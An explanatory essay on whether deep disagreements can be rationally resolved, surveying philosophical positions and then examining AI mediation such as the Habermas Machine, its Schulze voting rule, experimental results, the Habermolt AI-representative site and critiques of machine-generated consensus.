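The geologist could try this by setting geology aside and reading Genesis with the creationist. On a plain reading, God makes the animals before the first humans in chapter one, but makes a man before the animals in chapter two. Literal readers have replies to this, though hers would have to meet her own standard. She could in turn ask him how he knows that decay rates measured for little more than a century held for billions of years. He has good answers, but he would have to set out evidence he normally takes for granted. Neither challenge is likely to end the dispute, but each could show one of them that their standard is less simple than they thought.

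In 1986, Lugg saw no way to settle the dispute over affirmative action quotas, but he thought it might become resolvable, and that recent debate had moved towards a position both sides could accept. He offers no evidence of that movement. Nearly forty years later, in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, Michael Wee still uses affirmative action as an example of a deep disagreement, so any convergence has been slow.

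In *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, Phillips (2008) thinks that even if people can argue without shared premises, they still need some common language and certain commitments and abilities that concern the argument itself. They must be willing to examine a belief when the other person challenges it, and to respond rationally to evidence. They must also let each other speak, be sincere and clear, and be able to identify what they disagree about.

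The last ability is easy to underrate. In one of her examples, James denies that God exists and Aretha affirms it, but James means a creator of the universe and Aretha means a spirit that unifies it. Both believe in the spirit and neither believes in the creator, so they could argue for years even though they disagree only about what the word "God" means.

Phillips replies to Turner and Wright that an expert can often give a layperson the few facts an argument needs without providing a whole education. She accepts that people with little in common find the procedures harder to follow, because they have more assumptions to examine and care more about them. Two doctors with opposed views on bioethics may need hours to find the source of their disagreement but have only minutes to decide. She regards this as a practical difficulty, and adds that an argument that seems to have failed can still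 succeed later, because people may take weeks to give up a belief.

A creationist who accepts the Answers in Genesis rule doesn't meet Phillips's conditions, at least on this topic, because she isn't willing to examine her trust in scripture. Other creationists may be willing. Even then, "respond rationally to evidence" is purely procedural only if the parties agree on what counts as evidence. Phillips's conditions would keep the conversation honest and stop the parties from repeatedly arguing over words, but they probably couldn't settle this dispute without some shared view about sources.

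Popa (2022), in *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements*, questions whether any principles are so fundamental that they are beyond argument. "Neapolitans are the best judges of Neapolitan pizza dough" is a specific principle about whose word to trust, and nobody thinks it is beyond argument. Lynch's example, that a holy book is the best guide to the distant past, is also fairly specific. To defend it, a believer has to make a more general claim about how to choose between methods, and then defend that claim with one more general still. Popa sees no reason why this chain should ever return to its starting point, as Lynch's charge of circularity requires. Even very general principles can support one another, as when someone relies on an expert's testimony about induction.

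Popa is probably right that real disputes are seldom about whether to trust perception or inference in general. But an endless chain of reasons helps the parties no more than a circle does, because neither leads them to a premise that both accept. Popa accepts this and concludes that every genuine disagreement is deep. On this account, if Abel accepts Cain's premises and sees that they imply the conclusion, he never really disagreed and only needed reminding. If he rejects them, he and Cain now disagree about the premises too. This makes reminding sound easier than it is, since much of what Lugg calls exposing a hidden weakness would count as reminding for Popa, and it can take a great deal of skill.

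According to Popa, people resolve a genuine disagreement by experiencing the facts together. If two guests at a party cannot agree whether the living room has a fireplace, they should go and look. They need not agree on what makes something a fireplace, as long as both recognise one when they see it. Argument serves to find out whether such a test exists. A geologist and a creationist can visit a laboratory together and will agree on what the instruments read, but they cannot go and watch the Earth form. Popa concedes that some disputes, including many moral and religious ones, may have no facts that people could check together and may be irresolvable.

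### Changing the beliefs around a hinge

Pritchard accepts that nobody can argue a person directly out of a hinge commitment, but he thinks reasons can still change it indirectly. In his view, particular hinges all express one general commitment that we are not radically mistaken about the world, which he calls the über hinge commitment. The particular certainties it produces depend on a person's other beliefs. For example, most people today are certain that they have never been to the moon. If space travel became routine, someone might reasonably wonder whether their parents had taken them there as a child. They would have lost the old certainty without being argued out of it, because their ordinary beliefs about travel had changed, and those beliefs could have changed for good reasons.

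Pritchard therefore recommends working on the beliefs around the hinge rather than the hinge itself, starting from common ground. He thinks some common ground will always exist, because people who shared too few beliefs and hinges could not understand each other. The other person can use the same approach, so both are open to change. The approach is slow, and psychological obstacles may stop it, but he sees no obstacle in principle. As Johnson notes, this confidence depends on a limit to how much people's hinges can differ.

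Common ground may not be enough, however. Gariazzo (2025), in *Against Pritchard’s refutation of epistemic relativism*, reconstructs one of Pritchard's own examples, a dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and sets out what has to be true for reasons to resolve it. In the reconstruction, which needn't match the historical cardinal, four conditions hold:

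- Bellarmine treats the Bible as evidence about the location of heavenly bodies.
- He also accepts a principle for choosing between explanations, such as preferring the one that predicts more, and puts it first if the two conflict.
- He is willing to recognise the same observations as astronomers do.
- Those observations, given that principle, favour Galileo's view.

Before the observations, Bellarmine can hold both commitments without contradiction. Afterwards the commitments conflict, and he gives up the one he had ranked lower. Gariazzo argues that deep disagreements need not all have this structure. Pritchard could insist that any rational person would rank the commitments as Bellarmine does, but that would assume the conclusion he wants to prove.

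This objection suggests that a mediator should ask the creationist which commitment she would give up if a well-tested finding conflicted with her reading of Genesis. Asking whether she trusts science would be less useful, since she does on most subjects. Young, the Christian geologist, lets geology overrule flood geology, so on that question the indirect route is open. For someone who fully accepts the Answers in Genesis statement, the route looks closed. But her trust in that organisation's reading of Genesis may be an ordinary belief, which she might revise after talking to other Christians.

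Wee raises a different problem for Pritchard, that the parties may reason differently as well as start from different certainties. On Wee's account, deep disagreements are clashes over basic concepts of good reasoning, such as evidence or fairness. For example, a vaccine sceptic's model of evidence may be a child who first shows signs of autism shortly after a jab. If population statistics show no link, she concludes that the statistics must be missing something. She and a scientist can understand each other when they talk about evidence, but neither can correct the other by standards the other accepts.

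Wee thinks people can still change these concepts rationally, though by "extraordinary" means. They run into situations that show that their concept is inadequate for needs they had neglected or not known about. A policymaker who opposes quotas might change her mind after studying the history of oppression in her country and meeting its victims, and a politician who supports them might change hers after meeting people harmed by quotas. Ordinary arguments can help prepare for such a change, which is usually gradual and often comes with a move into a different community.

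In the same way, the creationist might take a job where success depended on knowing the ages of rocks, and slowly come to find her idea of evidence inadequate. This is a believable account of how people change, but calling the change "rational" is a stretch, because Wee offers no criteria fixed in advance for recognising an inadequate concept. A geologist who joined the creationist's church and came to find his own idea of evidence too narrow could describe his change in much the same terms.

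### Choosing methods for public use

Lynch thinks a circular defence gives an opponent no reason to change their mind, so he looks for practical reasons instead. Lynch (2009), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, adapts a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. In Lynch's version, people choose which methods of forming beliefs their society should favour, without knowing which methods they themselves will trust. He argues that they would favour methods that are repeatable, adaptable, public and widespread. For example, someone who might turn out not to share a revelation would not want the courts to rely on it. Lynch (2016), in *After the Spade Turns*, returns to the problem of reasons running out and calls his approach epistemic contractarianism.

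The blog post *Choosing epistemic methods* (2013) stresses that the players' reasons are practical and appeal to self-interest and mutual respect. It quotes Lynch's view that people who treat each other as "autonomous judgers worthy of equal respect" owe each other reasons even for their most basic methods.

The creationist could accept this and still believe Genesis. She might agree that state schools should teach what repeatable, public methods support, including radiometric dating, because she wouldn't want another religion's scripture to decide what her children learn. That agreement would be substantial, since much of the public dispute over creationism is about schools.

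She could also refuse to play, because she would have to set aside what she takes to be the most important thing she knows, and she may think it reckless to choose any rule without it. Even if she plays, the result doesn't show that public methods are more reliable about the past, because the players would have reason to prefer those methods even if they weren't. Lynch's proposal could therefore settle which methods the two should use together without resolving their disagreement about the age of the Earth.

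### Bringing in a third party

In the replies so far, the two parties have to persuade each other or find a rule they both accept. Memedi (2007), in *Resolving Deep Disagreement*, argues that some deep disagreements become rationally resolvable once one notices a third party. His example comes from the 2001 conflict in Macedonia between government forces and Albanian armed groups. The Macedonian-language media said Albanians had started it to create a Greater Albania, while the Albanian-language media said it was about greater rights for Albanians within Macedonia. Neither side conceded anything, and Memedi says the newspaper columns, read as a discussion between the two sides, showed a deep disagreement "of the highest magnitude".

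Memedi then argues that both sides wrote their columns to persuade the international community, by which he means the West, rather than each other. Each side could appeal to beliefs and values it shared with the West, but could not appeal to the other side in the same way. Memedi redraws the dispute as a triangle, with the West at the top as the judge of whose arguments are reasonable. With the West as the audience, the columns are normal arguments in Fogelin's sense, even though they were useless as arguments between the two sides.

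To identify such a third party, Memedi borrows two criteria from Bitzer's work on rhetoric. The audience must be open to influence and have the power to change things. The West met both criteria, but the media on each side met neither as an audience for the other. Anthony Blair told Memedi that the second criterion isn't always necessary. He had seen colleagues argue against university cuts that nobody could reverse, perhaps to put their opposition on record. Memedi accepts that such cases exist but keeps the criterion for Macedonia.

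Memedi's third party does much less than a typical mediator. It listens and judges, but it doesn't question the two sides, carry messages between them or suggest terms. It need not even know that the disputants have given it this role. Its verdict might also change neither side's mind. If the West had decided that the fighters wanted only greater rights, the Macedonian columnists could have gone on believing in the plan for a Greater Albania. The arguments would have settled what the West should think, and perhaps what happened next in the country, but not what the two sides believed.

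The evidence for his reading is also thin. Memedi had no space to quote the columns and calls his own analysis superficial. His claim about the columns' real audience relies heavily on the idea that trying to persuade the other side would have been naive. He proposes the third party only for this case and says he does not mean to generalise his criteria.

In *Commentary on Memedi*, Campolo (2007) welcomes the idea but sees no conflict with Fogelin, because Memedi has shown that one dispute was more tractable than it looked, and argument may still fail to resolve others. Campolo also notes that both sides in Macedonia already had the same audience in mind, which was "extremely good luck". Noticing this helps people understand the dispute, but it isn't yet a strategy for resolving disputes. It would become one if somebody could look for a suitable third party that the disputants did not have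 in mind. Campolo wants philosophers to develop that possibility if it exists, though he expects it to run into familiar obstacles.

If the geologist and the creationist argue before a school board, they are in Memedi's situation. Each can offer the board reasons that the other would reject, and the board can weigh them. If they argue over coffee, the creationist may still have God as an audience. Scott Jacobs, who studied preachers and their hecklers, told Memedi that such preachers are witnessing before God and treat God's evaluation as the standard for what they say. If the creationist is doing something similar, knowing this would help the geologist understand why his objections make so little difference, though he could not accept God as the judge of their dispute.

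### The problem of the criterion

People need a good method to sort true claims from false ones, but to know whether a method is good, they seem to need to know already which claims are true. This is the problem of the criterion, which the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus posed. Aikin (2020), in *What Optimistic Responses to Deep Disagreement get Right (and Wrong)*, argues that deep disagreement is an instance of it. The twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm described two responses. One can start from a method and accept whatever it supports, or start from some obvious truths and choose methods that fit them. Chisholm admitted that both beg the question.

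Aikin regards Memedi's third party as a method that Sextus had already considered. Told to believe the sage, Sextus asks "what sage?", because people who disagree about the facts will also disagree about who is wise. Aikin argues that the two sides of a fully deep disagreement won't accept the same judge, because accepting one would give them a shared way of settling the matter. He also doubts that the judge's power has anything to do with rationality, since winning by persuading a strong ally is no more rational than winning by being strong oneself.

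The same objection applies to an AI system that acts as a judge. The creationist can ask which system, who trained it and on what, instead of asking "what sage?"

Aikin's dilemma is sound, but part of its force comes from his definition. He defines an absolutely deep disagreement as one in which the parties share no relevant commitments or resources, which rules out every solution from the start. He acknowledges this, and treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many steps of argument the parties would need. No number of steps would be enough in an absolutely deep disagreement, and Aikin asks whether any real disagreements are like that. If few are, finding a shared judge is well worth the effort, even though it works only on disputes that were not absolutely deep.

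A mediator that drafts proposals and leaves the parties to judge them is in a better position than Memedi's judge. The parties don't have to believe the mediator or agree that it is wise, so the objection "what sage?" doesn't obviously apply. The creationist can accept a sentence because it fits scripture while the geologist accepts it because it fits the evidence, and neither has to adopt the other's criterion.

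But the mediator manages this largely by avoiding the disputed question. If a draft gives the Earth's age or ranks the two sources, one party will reject it. Both might sign "The Earth is very old", she meaning thousands of years and he meaning billions, but that would only hide the disagreement. The drafts that both can honestly accept will be about other things, such as what schools should do or exactly where the two differ. These can be valuable, but they don't answer the question that Sextus said nobody could answer without assuming what is in dispute.

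To write anything, the mediator also needs its own standards for which points are relevant, what makes a summary fair and when to stop revising. Even choosing between "know" and "believe" can mean taking a side. Each party can check whether a draft misstates their view, but will find omissions harder to notice. The mediator therefore avoids begging the question only if both parties agree on what counts as fair reporting. They may well agree, since people who disagree about Genesis can still recognise a misquotation. If they stop checking the drafts and sign because the system has been fair before, they are deferring to its judgement as they would to a sage's.

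A drafting mediator could also carry out the search that Campolo describes by questioning each party separately. If it found a source that both accepted, that source would settle the question, and the mediator would only have pointed to it. Patience matters on Aikin's account of depth, because a dispute that takes two hundred steps to resolve is too long for two friends over coffee, but perhaps not for a system that can keep track of every step. If the two hundredth step failed, the parties still would not know whether their disagreement was absolutely deep or needed a few more steps.

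## The view that AI can find common ground between opposed opinions

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper on the Habermas Machine, examines whether a language model can write a statement that people with opposed opinions will endorse. This is a more practical question than the one philosophers mostly ask about deep disagreement, which is whether reasons can end it. The paper starts from the premise that people need some agreement before they can act together, and that the usual ways of reaching it have serious faults. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together a random sample of the public to discuss a controversial issue, are slow, expensive and limited in size. Some members are heard more than others, some exaggerate their views to gain influence, and some say what they think the others want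 to hear.

Caucus mediation removes some of these pressures because the participants never talk to each other. The team trained an AI system to mediate this way and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

The machine doesn't depend on a premise that strong. Its designers want it to find common ground, which they define as information that the group accepts and can use in later proposals. They point out that someone may endorse a group statement because it reports a disagreement fairly, without sharing every opinion in it. Fogelin doesn't rule out that kind of endorsement. The team also claims that people's opinions moved closer together, which pessimists will find harder to reconcile with their view.

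### How the Habermas Machine works

Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion, which averages about 65 words and usually includes some reasons. A language model then uses all five opinions to draft sixteen candidate statements, each meant to express a view the group could accept.

A second model, the personalised reward model, then predicts how each person would rank the sixteen drafts. The team trained it on rankings from earlier participants, which they split into pairs and fitted with the standard Bradley–Terry formula. The formula gives each draft a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers draft A to draft B is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). Equal scores therefore give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance. The scores depend on what the person wrote, so a draft in favour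 of letting younger people vote will score high for someone who supports the idea and low for someone who opposes it.

An aggregation rule, which turns several people's rankings into one group choice, combines the five predicted rankings and selects a draft. The machine repeats this to produce a handful of winning drafts, the first that the five people see. They rate and rank these drafts, and the same rule picks the group's choice. Each person then writes a private criticism of it. The drafting model uses the criticisms, the opinions and the winning text to write new drafts, which go through the same predicted and real votes. In the experiments, the team stopped after one round of criticism and asked everyone to choose between the group's first choice and the revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

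When the team tested versions of the machine with parts missing, the predicted vote contributed most to people's endorsement. This vote also eliminates most drafts before anyone has read them. If the reward model wrongly predicts what the creationist would accept, it can eliminate the one draft she would have preferred, and she can criticize only the drafts that remain.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than those of late 2026. In the team's own comparison, the specially trained Chinchilla still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given instructions but no special training. It may not do better than a current model.

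### The Schulze rule

The drafts all come from one model and the same five opinions, so many of them are nearly identical. If the machine counted only first choices, these near-copies could change the result. Suppose three of the five people prefer statement A to statement B, so A wins by three to two. The model then drafts two more versions of A with slightly different wording, and each of A's supporters likes a different version best. B now wins with two first choices to one for each version of A, although nobody has changed their mind about the voting age.

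The Habermas Machine avoids this with an aggregation rule that *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) sets out in detail. The rule compares statements in pairs, and if one statement beats all the others, the rule selects it. Each version of A still beats B by three to two, so B cannot win.

Sometimes no statement beats every other statement in a head-to-head majority vote. Suppose nine people rank three statements. Four people prefer A to B and B to C, three prefer C to A and A to B, and two prefer B to C and C to A. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so each statement loses to one of the others.

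Schulze solves this by also counting indirect victories. A path is a chain of pairwise victories leading from one statement to another, and its strength is the smallest number of winning votes in the chain. C beats A directly with five votes. But A beats B with seven and B beats C with six, so A has a path to C of strength six. C's strongest path to A is its direct victory, which has strength five, so A ranks above C.

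| Pair | Strongest path in one direction | Strongest path in the other | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 7 | B to C to A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 | C to A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B to C: 6 | C to A to B: 5 | B |

A wins. In this example, the rule has in effect set aside the narrowest of the three majorities.

If we add a copy of A that everyone ranks directly next to the original, the copy has the same results against B and C as A does, because anyone who prefers A to B also prefers the copy to B. Any path that runs through the copy could run through A instead and be at least as strong. The copy therefore doesn't change any comparison among A, B and C, though it can win in A's place. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones.

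The guarantee applies only if every voter ranks the two statements next to each other, which real people often won't do. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) proved that with four or more candidates, near-copies can change a Schulze result however small the share of voters who rank another candidate between them. In his example, one of two near-copies wins when both are on the ballot, but if either is removed, a candidate that resembles neither wins.

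Such cases are probably rare in the Habermas Machine's real votes. Delemazure also proved that, with an odd number of voters, organisers can always safely drop at least one of two near-copies unless four or more candidates form a circle at the top. In the rankings he took from the Habermas Machine experiments, five people ranked four statements, so all four would have to be in the circle. Across these rankings, Scottish local elections and figure skating scores, he found that the closer two candidates were to being exact copies, the less often removing one changed the winner. Such cases may be more likely in the predicted votes, which have sixteen drafts each.

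The rule prevents vote-splitting, but it doesn't protect minorities. A statement that three of five people rank first will win no matter how much the other two dislike it. Unless designers choose a different rule, only the drafts and criticisms can protect the minority.

### Against human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators had training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group liked their work. In each round, the other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and endorsed the machine's statements more strongly.

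The machine's lead came partly from length, which affected people's ratings. Its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105. Its advantage in endorsement remained after the team controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, also rated the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages with outside judges, which goes further than the detailed results.

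The comparison shows that a language model can do this job somewhat better than a motivated amateur, but not how it would compare with a professional mediator, who would normally ask questions and might spend hours with each side. The team considers the machine's speed more important, since it writes a statement in seconds, while the amateur mediators took several minutes.

### Less divided groups

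The main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups across three cohorts, tested whether groups became less divided. Before and after the discussions, everyone rated their agreement with positions such as "Taxes are too high". The team measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20.

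The average agreement score rose by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third. When one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the group's score rises by 40 points, so an average gain of 8 points would result if one person switched in every fifth discussion. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar shifts in the other two.

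To test whether people had moved simply because they learned what others thought, the team had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement. Agreement in these groups did not change. This is the team's best evidence that the mediated process has an effect that exposure to other views alone does not. However, these participants also skipped the criticism stage, so the two conditions differed in more than the statement.

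The convergence may have little to do with AI. In an exploratory analysis, the team found a similar shift in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, and they suggest that caucus mediation may bring people together whether the mediator is a human or an AI. Those groups had no criticism stage either, so criticism is less likely to explain the effect. But their members had also read the machine's statement, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effects of the two statements.

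Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1%. Yet when asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion in 66.6% of rounds. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people reported no change but still preferred the group's wording to their own. Perhaps the machine wrote better than they did, or included a point they had always agreed with but hadn't thought to mention. Either way, a high endorsement rating is weak evidence that people have resolved their disagreement.

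### Majorities, minorities and criticism

Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the cohort. They might have liked it only because they had put work into it. To rule this out, the team gave 245 new participants revised statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received their criticisms and one that hadn't. The new participants ranked the statements that took account of the criticisms higher.

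Criticism also moved the group statement towards the minority's view. To measure this, the team used software that converts a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for a plain "no" and those for a plain "yes", and placed every opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated which weighted average of the majority's and minority's opinions best matched the group statement's position.

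Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the statements revised after criticism, their weight rose to 0.36. This is probably because the first statement suits the majority, so the minority criticises it more and the revision meets some of their objections.

Although the statements gave the minority slightly more than its share, participants' opinions tended to move towards the majority. The side that started larger grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the side that started smaller grew in 20% to 26%. The team found no relation between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it drifted, so they infer that people were moved by the content of the statements rather than by repeated exposure to the majority's side.

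The weights measure how far a text leans towards yes or no, but not whether it kept the minority's reasons. They are a rough measure even of leaning, since a person's place on the line between yes and no accounts for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own position.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online research platform. To test the machine on a more representative group, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike a normal assembly, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage.

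Agreement within groups rose, as it had before. Every group discussed the same questions, so the team could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
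| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three issues. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Opinion on Brexit did not change, and the team say entrenched views were to be expected on such an issue.

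Groups that never met might move in the same direction because some arguments are better than others, as Habermas would predict, or because the same model wrote all their statements. The team tested the second explanation by checking whether groups shifted more towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it, and found no significant relation. That makes a crude bias less likely. But the test covers only which side a statement took, and a model can also influence people by presenting one side's reasons more vividly.

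### Limits and later evidence

The team began with 10,000 questions that a language model had generated and kept about 5,500 after vetting them, partly to avoid provoking offensive comments. They acknowledge that the machine cannot check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. If the participants' opinions are ill-informed, the group statement may be too. The machine will not rule against the creationist as a judge would, but it also won't correct either party about something they could both look up. *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025) suggests that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand its design and see it as objective.

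All the participants lived in the UK. The team see no reason to think that the results depend on anything specific to the country, but no one appears to have replicated the experiments elsewhere. Some related studies have had similar results. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 people in 391 small groups in the United States. Some of them first talked through their own views with a chatbot instructed not to steer them. Their later discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of deliberative quality than those of people who had not reflected beforehand, and the benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. The chatbot prepared people for discussion but wrote no statement for them, so the study supports AI assistance in general more than the Habermas Machine's method.

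Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI in live disputes in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, assigning disputants to an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or none. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human novices did, and it suggested trade-offs more often. Its advantage in helping people find deals that benefited both sides was only marginally significant. Calming people and suggesting trade-offs would not help much with a disagreement about the age of the Earth, because people can disagree deeply without being upset, and a trade-off can't settle a factual question.

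People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The respondents had not seen any AI-written statements, and might have changed their minds if they had. Still, if sceptics stay away, the people who remain may be easier to bring together than the general public.

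### From five people to a thousand

A human mediator can handle five opinions, but not a thousand. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider whether an AI mediator could handle that many. They frame the problem using a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that broad participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A referendum includes everyone equally but involves little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly deliberates but includes few people.

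Newer language models can take in thousands of opinions at once, so the simplest approach would be to give the machine them all and optimise for endorsement. The team warn that this might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Such statements would also be hard to check, because no one could easily tell whether a text based on 1,000 opinions included some the model had made up.

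They propose working through groups of groups instead. A town could divide 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table. It would then treat the tables' statements as opinions and do the same within ten clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Residents could check their own table's statement and follow what happened to it at each later stage.

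This plan makes the process easier to inspect, but nobody has yet shown that it works, and the team call for tests. The results may still be bland, since each stage again selects for what most participants can accept. The process could also lose views that are thinly spread. If 100 of the 1,000 residents share an unusual opinion and one of them sits at each table, every table might leave it out, and there would be no sign in the later stages that a tenth of the town held it.

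The 2026 paper also examines fairness in each part of the machine. The reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, which would in effect miscount their votes. The team suggest showing participants the model's predictions and letting them correct mistakes. The drafting model had no mechanism for varying its drafts beyond avoiding exact duplicates. The machine also relies on people reporting their views sincerely. With real political stakes, some might exaggerate or misstate their views to pull the statement their way, and the team do not know how well the machine would work in that case.

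Tessler and colleagues explain more clearly here than in 2024 that common ground includes propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation without holding them as deep personal beliefs. A good statement might describe both what the group agrees on and what it disagrees on, and so set the agenda for a later discussion. The Habermas Machine can write such a statement for the geologist and the creationist. But the team trained it on people's preferences and quality ratings, so it will propose a precise account of their disagreement only if it predicts that they will rank that account above a more agreeable statement.

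### When AI represents the participants

The Habermas Machine still requires people to write, read and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work by giving each person an AI representative. The representative interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions without the user, write an opinion on their behalf, propose group statements and rank other representatives' proposals. The site applies the Schulze rule to these rankings to choose the winning statement, and recalculates the result whenever someone joins or changes something. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions among 159 representatives.

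The representatives' opinions were too similar to one another. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that representatives wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745. Those written after an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. The pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the language model's default view of a topic was replacing the user's.

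If so, representatives would serve people with unusual standards of evidence worst. A creationist's representative might turn her trust in Genesis into a moderate remark about respecting different perspectives. The other representatives would easily accept that remark, and the resulting consensus would not include her actual view. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a similar distortion in groups of AI agents that stood in for human groups working on a logic puzzle.

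Habermolt also provides some evidence on blandness. Low and colleagues used ten methods to write a group statement for each of ten discussions, then had two other language models rate how well each statement represented the participants and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's own method, with the Schulze rule, produced the most representative statements, but a single prompt telling one model to be specific produced the most actionable ones. Low and colleagues suggest that a statement close to everyone's view tends to be generic, while one that names an institution and a deadline will lose some supporters.

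The trade-off is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. One judge rated the specific statements as representing participants better than a baseline text in 26% of comparisons, and the other did so in 87%. No human participants rated the statements.

Users can correct anything their representative has written, and a weekly email invites them to review an action that may have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose representatives ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of these users toned down claims the AI had made too strongly. One, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. A correction updates the notes for future discussions, but the representative's earlier contributions don't change unless the user finds and edits each one.

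## The view that AI should help people examine a disagreement, not write their agreement

Habermolt's users can leave the writing, ranking and voting to software. Some critics think AI mediation is flawed even when people do those things themselves, because they do them alone. For Habermas, an agreement has authority because people reach it by giving reasons and answering each other's. On this view, it matters whether the geologist and the creationist put their objections to each other and heard the replies before endorsing a sentence about teaching pupils how scientists date rocks. That exchange would show each of them why the other accepts the sentence, whereas if they just approved wording that a model predicted they would both like, they would know little more than that they both like it.

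### What Habermas asked for

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine's designers misread Habermas. He draws on a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". Habermas treats openness to agreement as a condition for discussion, but he doesn't predict that discussion will end in agreement. He distinguishes communicative action, in which people are ready to be convinced, from strategic action, in which someone argues only to impose a position. Two people can deliberate well and still find their positions irreconcilable, and anything they do decide stays open to challenge.

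Palomo Hernández finds little of this in the machine. Participants work alone throughout and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. In his view, a session can succeed only by producing a group statement. He also objects that the model and its designers, not the participants, controlled the agenda. One of the designers' example questions was whether horoscopes are good for people to read. He accepts that this control over the agenda isn't strictly part of the machine, since a group could use it on its own questions.

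Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. That fits a 2022 predecessor, but the current machine uses the Schulze rule, which compares rankings and doesn't add up how strongly people feel. A group statement can also report a split instead of hiding it. The complaint about the missing exchange is much harder to answer. Participants see each other's reasons only in the model's wording, so the creationist can criticise a draft but can't ask the geologist what he meant.

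Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, also raises a worry about trust in *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post. He imagines citizens sitting in separate pods and making policy through the machine. They would avoid the friction of arguing with each other, but he thinks that friction is how people come to understand one another's values. He points out that the 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other more.

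Sætra also fears that people who see AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically, which would make the system a "consensus machine". Participants in those experiments did criticise the drafts, but they were asked to as part of the procedure, and people who used such a system every week might not do so.

### Discovering agreement or generating it

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to support public deliberation, but they distinguish systems that discover agreement from systems that generate it. Opinion mapping discovers agreement because it selects statements that people wrote themselves. Enríquez and colleagues describe a project that used similar software to show participants common ground they had expressed without realising that others shared it, so nobody had to change their mind. A system that generates agreement writes a new statement for people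 to accept, and Enríquez and colleagues think this risks replacing people's deliberation. Without deliberation, people may miss the learning that makes agreement valuable.

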